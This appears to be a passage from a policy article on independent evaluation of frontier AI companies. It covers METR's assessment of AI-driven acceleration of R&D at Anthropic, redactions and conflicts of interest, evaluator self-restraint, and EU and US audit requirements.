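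Inside access improved this analysis in three ways. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. METR also learned when most Anthropic employees first got access to each model, which is a better date for measuring progress than the public launch. Finally, it could compare employees' estimates of their own speedup with the rate at which the company's models improved. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Setting up an experiment faster is of limited use if the experiment then waits for computing power or produces nothing.

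METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Taken literally, this means that if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help.

METR could also check a public statement against a private one. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been true, but readers could easily have thought it meant a figure well below 2.

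The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, went further in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", whereas Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The estimate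 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it is consistent with both views.

#### Conflicts and redactions

METR aims to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. In this case it disclosed one team member's job talks with Anthropic, which Bak-Coleman later criticised.

It is hard to say which way those talks would have influenced the report. Doubled progress is a warning sign to regulators, but investors may find it attractive, and Anthropic had made its "may imminently meet" statement in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The finding about the early warning threshold was less convenient for Anthropic, since it suggested the company had been slow to recognise a risk. On the whole, the report doesn't read like an attempt to please Anthropic,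 but readers can't fully assess that because they can't see most of the important evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions and identify where redactions mattered, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

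### Is access the same as evidence?

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has argued that access is not evidence. METR's study partly supports this. Access gave METR evidence, but much of what reached the public was METR's judgement. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A judgement from someone who has seen the records is still worth more than a guess from someone who hasn't, but how much more depends on the evaluator's competence and honesty, and on whether the records were complete. When Anthropic let METR's team in, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's interviews the way they could repeat a public benchmark.

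If a second evaluator examined the same confidential records without first seeing METR's conclusions, its agreement with METR would be useful evidence even if Anthropic published none of the records. Disagreement would also be useful, because it would show how much of the result depended on judgement. Under the letter's condition on variety, companies should let evaluators report such differences. The condition does not require two evaluators to answer the same question, and OpenAI has given its four assessors separate tasks.

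Anthropic's reason for the redactions also deserves some weight. If the hidden material explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any detail of its research, and outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding too much. An independent body, such as a government institute with security clearance, could review disputed redactions without making the material public.

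### Do evaluators soften their findings?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information about their internal use of AI and access to their most capable internal models. METR writes, with unusual frankness, that its need for good working relationships with developers affected both the design of the pilot and its decisions during it.

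The companies could leave at any point before approving the release of their information, and METR would not then reveal that they had taken part. METR challenged redactions only in fairly serious cases, avoided obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editing, but METR might not have applied the same standard to flattering ones. Letting companies leave silently is harder to defend, because it could bias the whole exercise. If companies with something to hide leave and those with good results stay, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in it is true. This report names four large participants, so the effect may have been small, but readers can't rule it out.

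METR's reviews of Anthropic provide some evidence against the fear that critics lose access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with questions that METR considered too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

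Three months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access, and in October it offered METR desks. So at least one developer has tolerated public criticism from an evaluator. But this is only one case, and METR is the best-known evaluator, so dropping it would have attracted attention. A small evaluator with no other host would risk more by criticising a developer. METR had also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an embedded evaluator that publicly advised it to stop training a model.

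The terms have improved. In 2025, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed OpenAI's approval. In the 2026 pilot, companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the industry-wide report. Removing the right of approval protects an evaluator from direct censorship, but it does less to prevent the self-restraint METR describes, which comes from hoping to be invited back.

### What the EU and the White House require

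A developer is free to end a voluntary pilot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) sets out a more demanding goal, in which outsiders use deep access to confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with recognised standards. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

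The November pilots are nearer the bottom of this scale than the top. They last weeks or months, and the evaluators depend largely on OpenAI to select the records they see. An auditor guarding against deception would need to confirm that the records were complete, for example by drawing its own random sample from the company's systems.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official requirement. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account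 for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code does not require anyone to work inside the company, and the word "adequate" leaves much open to negotiation. Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels partly to give such words a definite meaning. The exception for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator could also weaken the rule while such evaluators are scarce. The Commission's work on who counts as qualified and independent will therefore affect how often developers can use the exception.

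In the United States, the White House Accord commits companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December.

The deadline gives every company on the list a reason to find an auditor, including those that have announced no embedded evaluators. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the commitments are voluntary. Auditors hired in December will also start without a common standard to audit against, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Until then, each company and its auditor could agree on their own measure of success, which would make the audits difficult to compare.
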